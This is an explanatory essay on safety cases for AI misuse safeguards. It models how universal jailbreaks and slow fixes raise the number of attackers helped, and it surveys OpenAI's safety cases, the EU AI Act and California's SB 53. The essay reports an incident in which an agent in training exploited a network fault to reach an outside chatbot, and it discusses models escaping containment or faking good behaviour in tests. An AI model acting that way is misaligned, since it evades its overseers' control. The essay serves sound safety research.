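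Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice can use Q answers a day, r answers from an unprotected model take r/Q days. Safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The delay reduces harm only if it makes people give up. It therefore matters how the required effort, E(r), grows with the number of answers an attacker wants, especially after a universal jailbreak is found. In AISI's test, an expert needed seven hours to find one. If it then worked on every request, E(r) would stay at about seven hours however many answers the attacker wanted, which would add little to a project lasting several weeks. A novice would probably take much longer to find the jailbreak, but wouldn't need to find it if somebody else published it.

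### A thousand would-be misusers

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. Each needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model. One person in ten is willing to work that long, so 100 people get useful help. Safeguards add 40 days of work, and only one person in a hundred would keep going for 60 days, so the number who get useful help falls to 10.

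Now suppose that someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the company takes a month to fix it. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, and those in the bad month succeed as often as they would without safeguards, the yearly total is

(11/12 × 10) + (1/12 × 100) = 17.5

One bad month raises the year's total by three-quarters. The same arithmetic gives the other figures in this table.

| Situation | People who get useful help in a year |
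|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 |
| Safeguards, with no universal jailbreak | 10 |
| One universal jailbreak, fixed in a day | 10.2 |
| One universal jailbreak, fixed in a month | 17.5 |
| Twelve universal jailbreaks, each fixed in a week | 30.7 |
| One universal jailbreak, fixed in a month in which attempts triple | 34.2 |

Fixing the jailbreak in half a month would lower the total from 17.5 to 13.75. Strengthening the safeguards so that only five people a year get past them in normal times would lower it to about 12.9. In this example, a faster response helps nearly as much as safeguards that are twice as good, but an attack success rate measured before release would reflect only the better safeguards.

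The last row tests an assumption in the model by Clymer and colleagues, that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. This assumption seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news.

The example also depends heavily on a number that no red team can measure. If four people in a hundred, instead of one, would persist for 60 days, the same safeguards would let 40 people through. Clymer and colleagues use surveys of experts to estimate attackers' willingness to persist, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. They call their formula a toy model with very uncertain inputs but argue that it is better than no model. Their argument seems right for comparing safeguards, because errors in the inputs partly cancel. It is less convincing when the formula is used to claim that risk is below a fixed threshold, because the errors don't cancel in that case.

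### Keeping the claim true after release

The imaginary company follows three rules. It releases the model only if its estimate of the harm is below T, it keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available, and it either fixes any dangerous weakness within a month or restricts access to the model.

Whether a month is fast enough depends on the type of harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, expected harm took about three months to exceed the threshold, because most attempts took a long time and many were still at an early stage when the jailbreak appeared. A one-month limit therefore left room for delay. It would be far too slow if a person could do serious damage within a few days of getting access, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

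The month also starts only when the company learns of the problem, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. To learn of jailbreaks sooner, the imaginary company pays for reports and buys jailbreaks from black markets whenever a novice could afford them. Few real companies do anything close to this, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

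Several claims in the safety case depend on expert judgement, including the claims that the test requests are representative and that the inputs to the harm calculation are cautious. Another claim is that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. The support given for this is that language models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That was a judgement about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to justify it again for each new model.

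### False refusals and different versions of a product

The safety case covers only harm, so a model that refused every request would pass. A decision about release also has to count the people whose legitimate work is blocked by safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report both how often their safeguards block harmless prompts and how easily attackers can bypass them. A company that reported only one of these figures could improve it simply by moving its classifier's threshold, which would make the other worse.

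GovAI also wants a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, because a company may sell the same weights with different safeguards to different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. A safety case for Fable provides almost no evidence about the safety of Mythos, which depends on how well Anthropic chooses and supervises Mythos users.

GovAI says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and that most current evaluations cover only the model, not the rest of the system. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists monitoring and access control among the main safeguards now in use, alongside training-data filtering and safety training. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard tests complete products, but only against static attacks from a fixed collection, so passing it would provide only part of the evidence that Clymer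 and colleagues ask for.

### What developers do now

OpenAI has started to use the language of safety cases, though mainly for a different threat. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that under these guidelines several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run.

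The adversary in these cases is the model in training, which might break out of its test environment. In November, OpenAI described its whole process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through the barriers around them, which is an adaptive test with a capable attacker.

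A real escape provides some evidence about response times. On 20 September an agent in training found a fault in a network service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes a delay in carrying out a decision to stop the model, but people may still need time to decide.

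OpenAI's process for addressing misuse resembles parts of the argument by Clymer and colleagues. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work and another before public release. OpenAI runs automated attacks against its leading models, outside testers examine the most capable ones, and after release investigators look for misuse across several accounts.

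The main difference is that the company doesn't commit to a number. With a threshold like T, an outsider could at least ask for the calculation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't release a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group recommends what that means in each case, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

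Other developers make similar promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such policies share, including plans to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities and to halt development if models develop dangerous abilities before suitable protections are in place. But the companies mostly judge their own compliance. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how each refers high-risk decisions to its own boards, councils or advisory groups.

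Outside scrutiny is growing. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it has invited four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors could check facts that matter greatly to a safety case but that outsiders cannot see, such as how long the company takes to fix a jailbreak.

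### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes running and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks. Under a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, safety measures should also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious retraining.

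Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum attack cost. A company could therefore run the required tests, find universal jailbreaks, and still have to decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's view. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document that developers can adapt, includes assessments of whether the framework is adequate, reports on each model, monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents. Carrying out these duties would give regulators much of the material for a safety case.

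California's SB 53, passed in 2025, takes a lighter approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) analyses for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then check their claims. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California law and the European one with a single process. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and can also apply to models it uses internally if the risk is that a model might evade human oversight.

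### Whether a higher attack cost is enough

Supporters of the attack-cost approach can point out that no leading model has a stronger guarantee against jailbreaks, so a company that waited for one would never release anything. Most would-be misusers have limited skill and patience, so a long enough delay should stop most of them. Delay also gives society time to prepare. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as another way to reduce harm. In the formula above, such measures lower D or the chance of success even when the attacker gets past the safeguards.

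This reasoning is strongest for harms that are limited in size and need many answers over several weeks. It is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose that T is 10 expected deaths a year and there are 1,000 attempts. If a successful attempt would cause one death on average, a success rate of 1% per attempt meets the threshold, and 300 independent trials without a success would support that claim. If a successful attempt would kill a million people, the rate must be no higher than

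10 / (1,000 × 1,000,000) = 1 in 100 million

By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 million trials without a success. No red team could run that many, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as that the physical steps after the model's advice are extremely difficult. That evidence might be good, but it wouldn't show how well the safeguards work.

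The extra work an attack requires can also drop suddenly, from forty days per person to almost none, once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Even if nobody does, better AI attackers may reduce it gradually. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, because even one brief failure could then allow that harm.

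For such harms, a developer could try to make the model incapable of helping, but this has proved difficult. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model performed no worse in biology than they would have expected without the cut. A more thorough filter might work better, but it would probably also remove knowledge that doctors and biologists need. A developer could instead offer the dangerous abilities only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos, or to no one. Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers, so the safety claim depends less on the model resisting every prompt. However, vetting also excludes legitimate researchers who fail the checks or never apply.

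Experts also disagree about who should decide how strong the guarantee must be. Singer and colleagues warn that early rules could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. They see California's approach as a way to collect evidence first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, proposes faster action. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and set the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.
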